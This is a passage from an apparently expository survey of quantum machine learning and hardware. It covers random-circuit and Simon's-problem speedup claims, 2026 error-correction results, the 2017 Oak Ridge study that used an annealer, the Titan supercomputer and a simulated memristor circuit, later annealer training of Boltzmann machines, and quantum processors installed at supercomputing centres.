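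A low parameter count can also be misleading. Ivezic describes a May 2026 study which reported that a quantum network used 94% fewer parameters than a classical model on images of handwritten digits. The quantum network ran only in simulation, and at the largest size it took about 121,000 seconds, compared with 98 seconds for the classical model.

Small tests can also exaggerate a quantum model's failure. The rates in the gum disease study are consistent with a test set of about 100 cases, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.1 in each score, more than the gap between the best quantum and classical models. The case against quantum models on ordinary data rests on similar results across many tests rather than on any single test.

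### Trainable models that are hard to simulate

*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) introduces the trainable generative models mentioned in the section on quantum machine learning. Each model takes an input string x and returns a random output string y. The more zeros x contains, the harder it is for a classical computer to produce outputs with the right probabilities. But if the training examples cover many different inputs, a classical computer can work out the model's settings from them.

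Each model has a shallow form, with many qubits and few steps, and an equivalent deep form, with fewer qubits and more steps. The researchers ran the deep form on 68 superconducting qubits with 12 layers, equivalent to 68 × 12 = 816 qubits in the shallow form. They generated training data from a model with known settings and trained two classical learners, a transformer and a set of decision trees, on the same data. The classical learners did about as well as the quantum model at small sizes but worse at larger ones.

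Classical computers can still simulate the 816-qubit version. For the harder range, the team reused results from an earlier random-circuit experiment on 67 qubits, which corresponds to 34,304 shallow qubits. They calculated that about a million samples would be enough to learn the settings at that size, and that a classical method would do worse even with 18,000 years on the Frontier supercomputer. The learning and the hard sampling therefore did not happen in one run. The data also came from a quantum model of the same kind as the learner, so the quantum learner started with the right form, while the classical learners had to learn it. The researchers say one remaining step is to find practical data that suit such models.

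In a second experiment, the team trained a processor to replace a long circuit that simulates a physical system with a short one that has nearly the same effect. The processor used 20 qubits for the system and 20 as helpers. The team proved that no efficient classical method can find such short circuits in general, unless classical computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. This could reduce the resources that quantum simulations need, but it does not make ordinary machine learning faster.

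### Speedup demonstrations

In 2025 Phattharaporn Singkanipa, Daniel Lidar and colleagues used two 127-qubit IBM processors to show an exponential speedup on a version of Simon's problem, a game in which the player must find a secret pattern of bits, s. The player can query a function that gives the same answer for two different inputs only if they differ by s. If s is 110, flipping the first two bits of any input leaves the answer unchanged. A classical player has to try inputs until two give the same answer, which takes tens of millions of guesses for a 50-bit secret. Each quantum query returns a random string that shares an even number of 1s with s. With s = 110, the possible strings are 000, 001, 110 and 111. Getting 001 shows that the last bit of s is 0, and getting 110 shows that the first two bits are equal, so s must be 110. For 50 bits, a few dozen quantum queries are usually enough.

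According to SciTechDaily's *Quantum Computers Just Reached the Holy Grail* (2025), the team kept the noise low enough by shortening the circuits, applying extra pulses that shield idle qubits from their surroundings, correcting for measurement errors, and limiting the number of 1s in the secret. This limit also makes the secret easier for a classical computer to guess, since a 50-bit secret with at most four 1s is one of about 250,000 possibilities instead of 10¹⁵. The speedup does not depend on any unproven assumption, because it is measured in numbers of guesses, but the researchers had to build the secret into the circuit themselves. Lidar says the result has no practical use beyond winning guessing games.

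Most claims that a quantum computer has outperformed every classical one rely on random circuit sampling, in which the machine runs a circuit of randomly chosen gates and returns strings of bits, some likelier than others. With enough qubits and gates, no known classical method can reproduce the right probabilities in a reasonable time, which also makes the quantum computer's output hard to check. In July 2026 a team from IBM and the University of Chicago reduced this problem by running such a circuit on 70 logical qubits with error detection, according to Rambler's *Квантовый компьютер за 15 минут провел расчеты, которые не под силу обычному*. The run took a little over 15 minutes. The encoding cut the effective error rate to a tenth of the physical one and let the team calculate a statistical lower bound on the result's accuracy.

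Google ran a different kind of experiment in 2025, which returns a few numbers instead of random strings. The chip runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and disturbs another, then runs it forwards and backwards once more. At intermediate circuit depths, the final state of one qubit is neither its starting state nor random, and a second quantum computer can check the result. In *Quantum computing*, a blog post from November 2025, Aaronson calls this a serious attempt at a verifiable quantum advantage, but warns that someone may yet find a fast classical method. He adds that the two largest known uses of quantum computers are still simulating quantum systems and breaking encryption, as they were thirty years ago.

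Quantum annealers have a similar record. In March 2025 Andrew King and colleagues at D-Wave reported in *Science* that an annealer had simulated disordered magnets (spin glasses) in minutes, and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match it. Groups at the Flatiron Institute and EPFL soon reproduced parts of the experiment on ordinary computers, using approximate methods. D-Wave replied that these simulations did not cover the hardest cases. Tomašev and colleagues list quantum simulation among the promising near-term directions, but D-Wave's experiment did not train a model or solve an optimisation problem. The next section describes an earlier test that used an annealer to train a neural network.

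### Four kinds of quantum hardware

The table compares typical quantum processors of the four main kinds as of late 2026. The last column gives the time each round of error-correction checks takes.

| Qubits made from | Number of qubits | Errors per two-qubit gate | Gate time | One round of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits (Google's Willow) | 105 | about 1 in 1,000 | tens of nanoseconds | about 1 microsecond |
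| Charged atoms, or ions (Quantinuum's Helios) | 98 | 0.8 in 1,000 | tens of microseconds, plus moving the ions | several milliseconds |
| Neutral atoms held by lasers | hundreds to thousands | 5 in 1,000 | under a microsecond, plus moving the atoms | about a millisecond or longer |
| Light | too different to compare | mainly lost light | set by the rate of light pulses | not yet established |

A superconducting qubit can interact directly only with its neighbours on the chip. Helios shuttles its ions so that any two can interact, but this is slow and adds errors. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) puts these added errors at about 0.5 in 1,000 per ion per full layer of gates. Aaronson reports that Oxford Ionics, owned by IonQ, has made a two-qubit gate with an error rate of only 0.1 in 1,000. When he wrote, nobody had shown such accuracy in a large programmable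 machine.

Neutral atoms are the easiest qubits to add in large numbers, and lasers can move whole blocks of them at once, but their gates are less accurate. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) estimates that lowering the gate error from 1% to 0.1% would cut the number of physical qubits per logical qubit about tenfold. Atoms also escape from their traps during long programs, so the machine must keep replacing them. According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), photographing the atoms to read their states takes most of the time in each round of error checks.

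Neutral-atom machines have run programs on 48 logical qubits at once, according to *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026). The quantum code stored three logical qubits in each block of eight atoms and could detect one error per block but not correct it. Researchers have also used neutral-atom logical qubits for a small machine-learning task, solving differential equations. The two-qubit gates in that experiment worked about 98.8% of the time, and their quality drifted between measurements, according to *Benchmarking a machine-learning differential equations solver on a neutral-atom logical processor* (2026).

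Optical hardware has the opposite strengths. The optical learning experiment produced a million pulses a second at room temperature with a fairly simple set-up, but it could not run general programs. Photons hardly interact with one another, which makes gates between them difficult, and every mirror, fibre and detector loses some of them. In 2025 the company PsiQuantum reported 99.2% accuracy for its basic two-photon operation, not counting lost photons.

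### Error correction in late 2026

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored logical qubits on Helios in versions of the colour code, which arranges the qubits on a triangular patch. The strength of a code is its distance, d. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors that occur together, and one of distance 3 can correct only one. If the physical error rate p is below the threshold p_th, the logical error rate falls with distance roughly as

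p_L ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Each step up in distance, from 3 to 5 or from 5 to 7, therefore divides the error rate by the same factor, Λ = p_th/p.

| Distance | Ions per logical qubit | Errors per million rounds of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 |

The team measured a Λ of about 12, compared with 2.14 in Google's 2024 demonstration on superconducting qubits, according to Naru News' *What is quantum error correction*. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives the previous best as Willow's 772 errors per million rounds. The new figure of 5 per million is uncertain because it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, and the true rate could be nearly twice as high.

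Much of the improvement came from correcting leakage, in which an ion leaves the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1. The researchers used laser pulses to return leaked ions to these levels, which lowered the logical error rate by a factor of four at distance 3 and eight at distance 5. The test also included gates between logical qubits, which failed about 7 times in 100,000 at distance 5, compared with 95 for unprotected gates.

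Helios can hold only one logical qubit of distance 7, but other codes need fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) stored two logical qubits in 20 ions, not counting those used for the checks, and reduced errors 4.5-fold by moving from a smaller version of the code to a larger one.

Lavasani and colleagues tested only Clifford gates. A classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of these, so a quantum advantage requires at least one other kind, usually the T gate. With most codes, the machine can't apply a T gate directly to protected data, so it prepares a special qubit called a magic state, checks it, and consumes it to perform one T gate. By some estimates, a large quantum computer would devote up to 95% of its capacity to making magic states, according to OKdiario's *40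 veces menos errores y un 99,99 % de fidelidad*.

In October 2026 Google reported progress in *Science* on producing magic states. *Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026) describes the method, magic state cultivation, which grows a state step by step and discards it if any check finds an error. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the experiment used 54 of Willow's 105 qubits. About 8% of attempts passed every check, and the error rate of the remaining states fell from 0.44% to between 0.01% and 0.02%. According to OKdiario, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would require magic states with about one error in 10 billion. That error rate is about a million times lower than Google's, although larger versions of the method should have fewer errors.

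### What a useful learning task would need

A rough calculation shows how far these machines are from a learning task that might matter to scientists. Learning the sizes of all the Pauli properties of a material that 50 qubits can represent would take 100 logical qubits with the two-copy method. If preparing the two copies takes 10,000 layers of gates, the 100 qubits go through a million steps in all. For nine runs in ten to succeed, each qubit could fail at most about once in 10 million steps.

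The table extrapolates the measured error rates to larger codes until they meet this target. It assumes that ions need one 5-millisecond round of checks per layer, and that superconducting qubits need as many rounds per layer as the code's distance, each taking 1.1 microseconds. The two-copy method needs about 1.4 million runs to learn each property to within 0.1.

| | Ions | Superconducting qubits |
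|---|---|---|
| Errors per million rounds now, at distance 7 | 5 | 772 |
| Reduction for each step up in distance | 12 times | 2.14 times |
| Distance needed | 11 | 41 |
| Physical qubits per logical qubit | 181 | 3,361 |
| Physical qubits for 100 logical ones | 18,100 | 336,100 |
| Time per run | 50 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Time for 1.4 million runs | 2.3 years | 7.5 days |

The ion machine needs far fewer qubits, but the superconducting one is more than 100 times faster. These counts leave out the qubits that make magic states. Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 ions, or about 900,000 qubits on a superconducting rival, as reported in UA.News' *Quantinuum заявила о рекорде коррекции квантовых ошибок*. Quantinuum has an interest in the comparison because it sells ion machines, but both figures are plausible given the table. Either machine would be hundreds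 or thousands of times larger than today's.

The magic states would also have to improve. If a tenth of the million steps were T gates, each run would use 100,000 magic states, and states as good as Google's would introduce 10 to 20 errors. The superconducting estimate assumes that the error rate keeps falling through 17 more increases in distance. In 2024 Google tested a simpler code on about 60 qubits and found bursts of errors, roughly one an hour, that affected many qubits at once. If the frequency of these bursts grew in proportion to the number of qubits, a machine with 336,100 qubits would have more than one a second.

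Measuring one copy at a time would take about 10¹⁵ runs, or about 16 million years on the superconducting machine. But a scientist rarely needs all 4⁵⁰ properties of a material. Measuring 200 chosen properties separately, 100 times each, would take 20,000 runs, which the superconducting machine would finish in two and a half hours. It would also need half as many logical qubits as measuring two copies together.

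## The Oak Ridge study that used all three kinds of machine

In *A Study of Complex Deep Learning Networks*, Potok, Schuman and colleagues (2017) tried an annealer, a supercomputer and a neuromorphic design on the same problem. The researchers, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the University of Southern California and the University of Tennessee, used each machine to address a different weakness of deep learning. Most networks have no links between units in the same layer, because such links make training very slow. People usually choose a network's size and shape by trial and error. Conventional chips also use a lot of power to run the finished network.

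The study used MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, for all three machines. The researchers chose it because the annealer had only about 1,000 qubits, too few for larger images.

| Machine | Weakness | Type of network | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Wave annealer | No links within layers | Boltzmann machine | 88.53% |
| 500 nodes of the Titan supercomputer | Design by trial and error | Convolutional network | 98.5% |
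| Simulated memristor circuit | High power use | Spiking network | about 90% |

### Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that are each on (1) or off (0). Every combination s of unit values has an energy, which depends on a bias bᵢ for each unit and a weight wᵢⱼ for each link:

E(s) = −Σᵢ bᵢsᵢ − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The machine produces each combination with probability

P(s) = e^(−E(s)) / Z

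where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all combinations. With two units, one link of weight 1 and no biases, the combination 11 has energy −1 and the other three have energy 0. Z is 2.72 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5.72, so both units are on 47.5% of the time.

Some units, called visible, hold the data. The others, called hidden, are free to capture patterns in it. Training changes each weight by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩_data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩_model)

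The first bracket is how often units i and j are on together when the visible units hold training examples, and the second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely. The number ε is the learning rate. If both units in the example are on in 80% of the training data and ε is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.475) ≈ 0.03.

The free-running average is the hard part to compute, because with 80 units Z has 2⁸⁰ terms, or about 10²⁴. Classical programs therefore estimate the average from samples, usually by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly resets each unit at random, with probabilities that depend on the current values of its neighbours. This can take a very long time if the machine has several groups of low-energy combinations separated by high-energy ones, because the sampler tends to stay in one group.

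Restricted Boltzmann machines avoid much of this work by linking visible units only to hidden ones. Once the image is fixed, the hidden units are independent of one another, so a GPU can sample them all at once. Links between hidden units remove this shortcut, because the program cannot sample either linked unit without knowing the other's state. For example, a hidden unit that receives a total input of 1 from the image turns on 73% of the time. If it also has a link of weight −2 to a hidden neighbour that is on, its total input falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. *Quantum Boltzmann Machines using Parallel Annealing for Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that researchers often consider classical training intractable when any unit can link to any other.

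An annealer is a natural candidate for this job because its qubits have an energy of the same form, and the low-energy states its runs end in can serve as samples. Adachi and Henderson had already used a D-Wave machine in place of Gibbs sampling in *Application of Quantum Annealing to Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2015).

### Training on the annealer

Potok and colleagues trained a restricted Boltzmann machine and a version with some links between its hidden units, which they called a limited Boltzmann machine. The extra links followed the wiring of the D-Wave chip. The chip's qubits are grouped in cells of eight, where each of four qubits connects to all of the other four, and a few more links join neighbouring cells.

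A follow-up paper from the same project gives more detail. According to Liu, Spedalieri and colleagues (2018), in *Adiabatic Quantum Computation Applied to Deep Learning Networks*, the annealer held only the 80 hidden units. The 784 pixels and 10 units for the digit labels stayed on a classical computer. The procedure for each image was:

1. The classical computer multiplied the pixels by their weights and added up the results, which gave one bias for each hidden unit.
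2. It loaded these biases and the links between hidden units onto the annealer, which took about 10 milliseconds.
3. The annealer ran 100 times. Each run took 20 microseconds, plus 120 microseconds to read out the qubits.
4. The classical computer used the samples to estimate how often each hidden unit was on, reconstructed the image and adjusted the weights.

This adds up to 24 milliseconds per image, of which annealing took 2. The team used 6,000 training images, a tenth of the full set, because they shared the machine with many other people. At this rate, 25 epochs, or passes through those images, would take an hour. Liu and colleagues also cite a D-Wave study in which requests sent over a network took about 340 milliseconds each. At that speed, the same training would take 14 hours.

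The table shows the results at selected epochs. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original images and the machine's reconstructions.

| Epoch | Accuracy without links | Accuracy with links | Error without links | Error with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.62% | 83.48% | 132,283 | 123,162 |
| 10 | 86.93% | 86.75% | 102,641 | 93,042 |
| 21 | 88.23% | 88.20% | 89,213 | 73,643 |
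| 23 | 87.20% | 88.38% | 87,679 | 72,396 |
| 25 | 87.55% | 88.53% | 86,850 | 71,168 |

After 25 epochs the linked machine was one percentage point more accurate and had an 18% lower reconstruction error. Its error was lower at every epoch, so that difference is probably real. The difference in accuracy is less convincing, because the unlinked machine's accuracy fell by a point between epochs 21 and 23, and its best result was only 0.3 points below the linked machine's best.

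The linked machine also did worse at first. The researchers then gave the links new random values in each of the first three epochs and began training them only in the fourth. They called the choice of three epochs rather arbitrary.

It is also unclear how much the annealer contributed. Liu and colleagues write that the unlinked machine used one step of ordinary Gibbs sampling, so the comparison changed both the network and the sampling method. The linked machine also had few extra links. Its eighty hidden units fill ten cells, with 160 links inside the cells and a few dozen between them, compared with 63,520 weights between the visible and hidden units.

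A classical computer can sample a layer this small exactly. Only a few links join one cell to the next, so a program can work through the cells in turn without listing all 2⁸⁰ combinations. D-Wave's simulator uses such a method. At this size the task was already easy for an ordinary computer, though Potok and colleagues wrote that the annealer could find good values for the links in a tractable time as networks grow more complex.

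### Searching for network designs on Titan

Titan, then the fastest US supercomputer for open science, had about 18,000 GPUs. Earlier attempts to split one network across many GPUs got no faster beyond about 64. The Oak Ridge team instead trained thousands of separate networks, which required almost no communication between GPUs.

The study's program, MENNDL, treats each network design as an individual in a population. It trains and tests 500 designs at once, combines the settings of the best ones to make 500 new designs, and repeats this for 32 generations. Training and testing all 16,000 networks took 500 nodes three hours, or less than six minutes of node time per network.

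The search started from LeNet, a standard network for handwritten digits, and changed only five settings, including the patch size, which is the area of the image that each filter covers.

| Setting | Usual LeNet | Best design found |
|---|---|---|
| First layer: filters | 20 | 29 |
| First layer: patch size | 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 |
| Second layer: filters | 50 | 67 |
| Second layer: patch size | 5 × 5 | 3 × 3 |
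| Fully connected layer: units | 500 | 590 |

The best design classified 98.5% of MNIST images correctly, which Potok and colleagues describe as a slight improvement on their starting network. This is a modest result, since a version of LeNet published in 1998 already reached about 99%, but MNIST was too easy to show what the method could do. The search also picked its winners by their test scores, so the best of 16,000 scores probably overstates the network's accuracy a little.

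### The simulated memristor circuit

The team simulated the neuromorphic part of the study instead of running it on a chip. They used another evolutionary search to produce small spiking networks that each recognised one digit, and showed them the images as a moving scan because spiking networks process signals over time. Together, the networks reached about 90% accuracy. The team then used circuit-simulation software to estimate how much power one of the networks would need if memristors stored its weights. That network separates zeros from other digits and has 128 neurons and 357 synapses.

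The estimate was 304.3 milliwatts at a clock speed of 16.67 megahertz, with an energy of 18.26 nanojoules. It would be easy to take the second figure as the energy needed to classify an image, but it is the energy of a single clock cycle. At 16.67 megahertz a cycle lasts 60 nanoseconds, and

0.3043 watts × 60 nanoseconds = 18.26 nanojoules

The same is true of the 5.24 nanojoules per spike that Potok and colleagues report for the analog part of the circuit, which is that part's power, 87.43 milliwatts, multiplied by the length of one cycle. An image takes many cycles. The network would use about 0.5 microjoules per image if the scan delivered one column of 28 pixels per cycle, and about 14 microjoules if it delivered one pixel per cycle. Recognising all ten digits would take at least ten such networks.

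The simulated circuit also uses a lot of power for its size. IBM's TrueNorth used 63 milliwatts for a million neurons, although it updates them only about 1,000 times a second. Over 70% of the simulated circuit's power went to digital components that delay the spikes, not to the memristors.

### The claim that the machines could work "in tandem"

The study consists of three separate experiments on the same set of images, one of them a simulation. No data passed between the machines. Titan did not design the Boltzmann machine, and the memristor circuit did not use weights from the annealer or from Titan. Potok and colleagues still concluded that their results show the feasibility of using the three machines "in tandem", and the abstract of the 2018 journal version of *A Study of Complex Deep Learning Networks* repeats this.

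The researchers chose not to rank the machines. They argued that comparing speeds would reveal little about the weaknesses they wanted to address, and that comparing accuracy would not help because the test problem was almost solved. The machines also ran different kinds of network, since a convolutional network doesn't map naturally onto an annealer. These are good reasons not to compare the annealer with Titan, but they don't explain why the study lacks a conventional baseline for each task, such as classical sampling of the same linked Boltzmann machine or a low-power digital chip running the same spiking network.

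Potok and colleagues proposed a combined system. It would use Titan to design a convolutional network for images and the annealer to run that network's last layer or two, where there are fewer inputs and extra connections might help most. A spiking network would handle changes over time, and the system would merge the results. They left testing it to future work.

The annealer's speed would have been a serious problem. At 24 milliseconds per image, it would take 24 minutes to go through MNIST's 60,000 training images once, while a small network on a GPU would take seconds. Potok told The Next Platform, a computing news site, that the real test would be merging the convolutional and spiking networks. He did not expect such a mixed machine within five years.

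The US Department of Energy later awarded Potok's team nearly $2 million over three years to apply deep learning to scientific data, as Jones reported for Oak Ridge. In the same article, Potok said the study had revealed capabilities "not feasible with conventional computing architectures", but the experiments do not support that claim.

### Neutrino data

The 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues also covers a harder problem from Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, which was to work out from detector readings which of 11 regions a neutrino had struck. Titan did best on this problem. An improved MENNDL, which could also change the number and type of layers, tested nearly 500,000 networks on 18,000 of its nodes in under 24 hours. The best network was right 82.11% of the time, compared with 77.88% for the standard network.

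The spiking network also did better on these data, because the detector records when each signal arrives and those times can serve directly as spikes. With only 90 neurons and 86 synapses, it reached 80.63% accuracy using one of the detector's three views, compared with 80.42% for a convolutional network limited to the same view. The researchers estimated that a memristor version would use 1.66 microjoules per classification, about 90 times the energy they reported for the MNIST network. Unlike the MNIST figure, this one covers a whole classification, but it also comes from a simulation.

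For the annealer, the team connected each hidden unit to only a 4 × 4 square of pixels, so that the 168 links between hidden units would matter more. They trained five machines with links and five without, all starting from the same classically trained network. The linked machines had a lower average reconstruction error. The repeated runs made this a better test than the one on MNIST, but it again had no classical sampler for the linked network as a comparison. The team had not yet built the combined system they planned.

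*Dynamic Topology Reconfiguration of Boltzmann Machines on Quantum Annealers* (Liu, Yao and Spedalieri, 2020) then studied which hidden units should share a cell. Each qubit connects to at most six others, so this grouping determines which links the network can have. Changing the layout during training helped. In MNIST simulations, the best method reached the same error by epoch 160 as a fixed layout did at epoch 200. The paper explicitly does not claim a quantum speedup.

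### Boltzmann machines on newer annealers

D-Wave's current Advantage2 has over 4,400 qubits, according to *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), but its samples still deviate systematically from the ideal distribution. One cause is temperature. A Boltzmann machine at inverse temperature β produces combinations in proportion to e^(−βE), and training normally assumes that β is 1. In the two-unit example, a β of 2 would raise the chance that both units are on from 47.5% to 71%, so training would change the weights by the wrong amounts.

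Studies have reached different conclusions about whether annealers improve training. In *Comparison of D-Wave Quantum Annealing and Gibbs Monte Carlo*, El-Yazizi and Koshka (2025) found that annealing and Gibbs sampling mostly sampled the same high-probability states, which matter most for training. The annealer found somewhat more groups of low-energy states, but many of the extra ones had lower probability. In *Investigation of D-Wave quantum annealing for training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, they combined samples from both methods and still saw no improvement in training. They note that annealers are getting better at finding the lowest energy, which may make them worse samplers because more runs return the same answer.

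Kim, Ghym and Park (2025), in *Diabatic quantum annealing for training energy-based generative models*, got a better result by annealing for only 5 nanoseconds. Theory predicts β for such short runs, and the researchers corrected the remaining error by rescaling the weights. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with 784 visible and 1,200 hidden units on 1,984 qubits. It reached a lower reconstruction error than one trained with classical sampling, and each sample took 0.26 milliseconds instead of 16.3.

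However, the classical program seems to have been slow. It ran 100 Gibbs steps per sample, while the researchers say that 5 or 10 are common. The network has about 18,000 links, so 100 steps need under 4 million multiply-adds, which is very little work for a GPU. A well-written GPU program would probably remove most or all of the speed advantage.

*Multi-Mode Quantum Annealing for Generative Representation Learning with Boltzmann Priors* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a system that also uses a linked hidden layer, in a form close to the Oak Ridge proposal. An ordinary neural network compresses each image into up to 2,000 on/off values, and a Boltzmann machine on an Advantage2 annealer learns which combinations of values occur together. A second network turns the combinations back into images. In this system, the classical computer and the annealer do exchange data throughout training.

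The system learned faster and reconstructed images of digits, clothes and faces more accurately than one in which the compressed values were independent, so linking the values with a learned Boltzmann machine helped. Kim and Park did not train the same model with classical sampling, so the test doesn't show that the annealer was necessary. *Quantum Annealing* (2026) describes work on training with annealers as proof of principle.

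### Network search and neuromorphic hardware since

The search on Titan has held up best of the three ideas, and it needed no new kind of hardware. In 2018 the Oak Ridge team used MENNDL on Summit, Titan's successor, to design networks that analyse electron microscope images. Other groups developed their own automated searches, some of which save computing time by sharing weights between candidate networks instead of training each one from scratch.

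Neuromorphic research at Oak Ridge and the University of Tennessee continued to depend on simulation. In an interview with the supercomputing conference SC26 (2026), Schuman said she had used Summit and Frontier to model unbuilt neuromorphic systems with billions of neurons. She called it ironic to use such power-hungry machines to design low-power ones. She also said that the shortage of hardware had held back her work throughout her career. Companies are waiting for a compelling application before they build more chips, and researchers struggle to develop one without chips to test it on.

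## Quantum processors installed at supercomputing centres

The Oak Ridge team never connected its three machines, but several supercomputing centres have since linked quantum processors to their systems so that one program can use both. Most of the processors are small. Two have 20 qubits, few enough for an ordinary laptop to simulate exactly, since 2²⁰ amplitudes take up only 17 megabytes. The centres bought the processors mainly to learn how to run such machines beside a supercomputer.

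### What the centres have installed

| Centre | Classical system | Quantum processors |
|---|---|---|
| AIST, Japan | ABCI-Q's GPU system, about 2,000 H100s | Fujitsu, 64 superconducting qubits; QuEra, 260 neutral atoms; OptQC, light |
| RIKEN, Japan | Fugaku and ROQUO | IBM, 156 superconducting qubits; Quantinuum, ions |
| Oak Ridge, United States | Test system | IQM, 20 superconducting qubits; Quantum Brilliance, three small diamond machines |
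| Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Germany | SuperMUC-NG | IQM, 20 superconducting qubits |
| CSC, Finland | LUMI | VTT, 50 superconducting qubits |

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) runs ABCI-Q, the most varied of these systems. According to AIST's *ABCI-Q*, dedicated lines connect its GPU system to three quantum computers, which users reach through the GPU system. The superconducting and neutral-atom machines opened to outside users in March 2026 (AIST, *ABCI-Q Starts Providing Quantum Computers Externally*, 2026). The third will be optical, and AIST (2026) reported in July that OptQC's first optical computer had begun operating on the site as a step toward it. Researchers could use the platform before its quantum processors were ready. *A Model Context Protocol Server for Quantum Execution in Hybrid Quantum-HPC Environments* (2026) describes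 running classical work there and sending quantum circuits to a Quantinuum machine over the cloud.

RIKEN, Japan's national research institute, has done the largest joint quantum–classical calculations. IBM unveiled a quantum computer at RIKEN's Kobe centre on 24 June 2025, the first of its generation outside the United States, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Quantinuum's Reimei quantum computer was linked to the Fugaku supercomputer in spring 2025, and Quantinuum (2026) announced in April that RIKEN had bought a second machine to extend the platform. RIKEN then completed ROQUO, a GPU supercomputer intended as the core of a national quantum–classical platform (RIKEN, 2026). It has 135 nodes and reached 19.8 petaflops (19.8 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second) on a standard test.

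Oak Ridge's 20-qubit IQM machine, Pathfinder, started work on 16 June 2026 (ORNL, 2026). The laboratory's researchers had previously tested their joint software on simulated quantum computers. In Europe, the EuroHPC programme has bought two neutral-atom simulators and announced eight other quantum computers. Engineers finished the first installations in 2025, according to *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (Buchs, Beck and colleagues, 2025), an overview by staff of ten computing centres and laboratories.

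### An iron–sulfur molecule on Fugaku

*Closed-loop calculations of electronic structure on a quantum processor* (Shirakawa, Robledo-Moreno and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest joint calculation so far by a quantum processor and a supercomputer. It used all 152,064 available nodes of Fugaku to estimate the lowest energy of the electrons in a cluster of four iron and four sulfur atoms. Much of the chemistry in some proteins takes place at such clusters.

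The model has 54 electrons in 36 orbitals, with 27 electrons of each spin. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵ ways to place them, called configurations, and the true state is a mixture of them. The largest exact calculations handle about 10¹². The method therefore assumes that a small share of the configurations matters, and uses the quantum computer to suggest which ones:

1. An IBM Heron processor prepares an approximate state of the molecule on 72 qubits, one for each orbital and spin, with five more as helpers. It measures the state 500,000 to 750,000 times. Each result is a string of 72 zeros and ones that describes one configuration.
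2. Fugaku repairs results that noise has damaged. A string with 28 spin-up electrons must be wrong, for example, so the program flips a bit that is likely to be the faulty one.
3. Fugaku selects up to 10¹⁰ configurations and calculates the mixture of them with the lowest energy.
4. An optimiser uses the energies to change the settings of the quantum circuit. The most important configurations carry over to the next round.

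Step 3 never gives an energy below the true one, so a lower result is always closer to the true energy. Suppose configuration A has energy 0, configuration B has energy 1, and the coupling between them is −1. The best mixture of the two has energy −0.62, which is lower than A alone. Adding more configurations can only lower the energy or leave it unchanged.

The program generates most of the 10¹⁰ configurations by splitting each string into its spin-up and spin-down halves and combining every half with every other. With 500,000 measurements from the quantum processor, at most one configuration in 20,000 can have come directly from that round's results.

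The researchers kept both machines busy by working on two sets of circuit settings at once. While Fugaku calculated energies for one set, the quantum processor measured the other. They chose the number of Fugaku nodes so that both steps took about the same time. The largest energy calculations took 15 to 20 minutes on all of Fugaku. After the first five rounds, neither machine was idle for long.

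The table compares the result with classical methods. Energies are in hartrees, the unit that chemists use for electrons.

| Method | Energy |
|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock, which treats electrons as nearly independent | −326.547 |
| Earlier result with quantum data | −326.635 |
| CISD, a simple classical correction to Hartree–Fock | −326.742 |
| Heron and Fugaku, best calculated value | −326.912 |
| Heron and Fugaku, extrapolated to an exact state | −327.118 |
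| DMRG on one GPU server | −327.245 |

The last row comes from *Hunting for quantum advantage in electronic structure calculations* (Legeza, Menczer and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method that arranges the orbitals in a line and stores the state as a chain of matrices, keeping only the strongest links between neighbours. The calculation took 12.6 hours on a single Nvidia server with eight GPUs. Several of the researchers work for Nvidia, but a separate DMRG study reached almost the same energy.

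The joint calculation's best energy is 0.33 hartrees above the DMRG value. Chemists usually want errors below 0.0016 hartrees, about 200 times smaller. The gap is more than twice the energy of the carbon-carbon bond in ethane. Fugaku draws up to about 30 megawatts, so one 20-minute calculation at full scale could use 10,000 kilowatt-hours, compared with fewer than 200 for the whole DMRG run.

It is also uncertain how much the quantum processor contributed. *Improved quantum sampling methods for molecular simulations* (van Rossum, 2026) found that configurations drawn uniformly at random can reproduce benchmark results of this method if researchers do not limit the size of the classical calculation. Noise makes the quantum samples more varied, which gives the classical computer more configurations to work with. *Critical Limitations in Quantum-Selected Configuration Interaction Methods* (2025)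 found that, for a smaller iron–sulfur cluster, quantum selection needs more configurations than a good classical method to reach the same accuracy.

In *Observation of Improved Accuracy over Classical Sparse Ground-State Solvers* (2026), an IBM team built a problem on which the method, run with a Heron processor, found a lower, more accurate energy than standard classical selection rules did. Other classical programs designed for that kind of problem could still solve it.

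### One job at Munich

*Enabling Hybrid HPCQC Workflows with a Heterogeneous Software Stack* (Farooqi, Mansfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller job, run on SuperMUC-NG, near Munich, and the centre's 20-qubit IQM processor. The job estimates the energy of a hydrogen molecule using four qubits. In each round, the quantum processor runs 16 circuits, and the supercomputer uses the results to choose settings for the next round.

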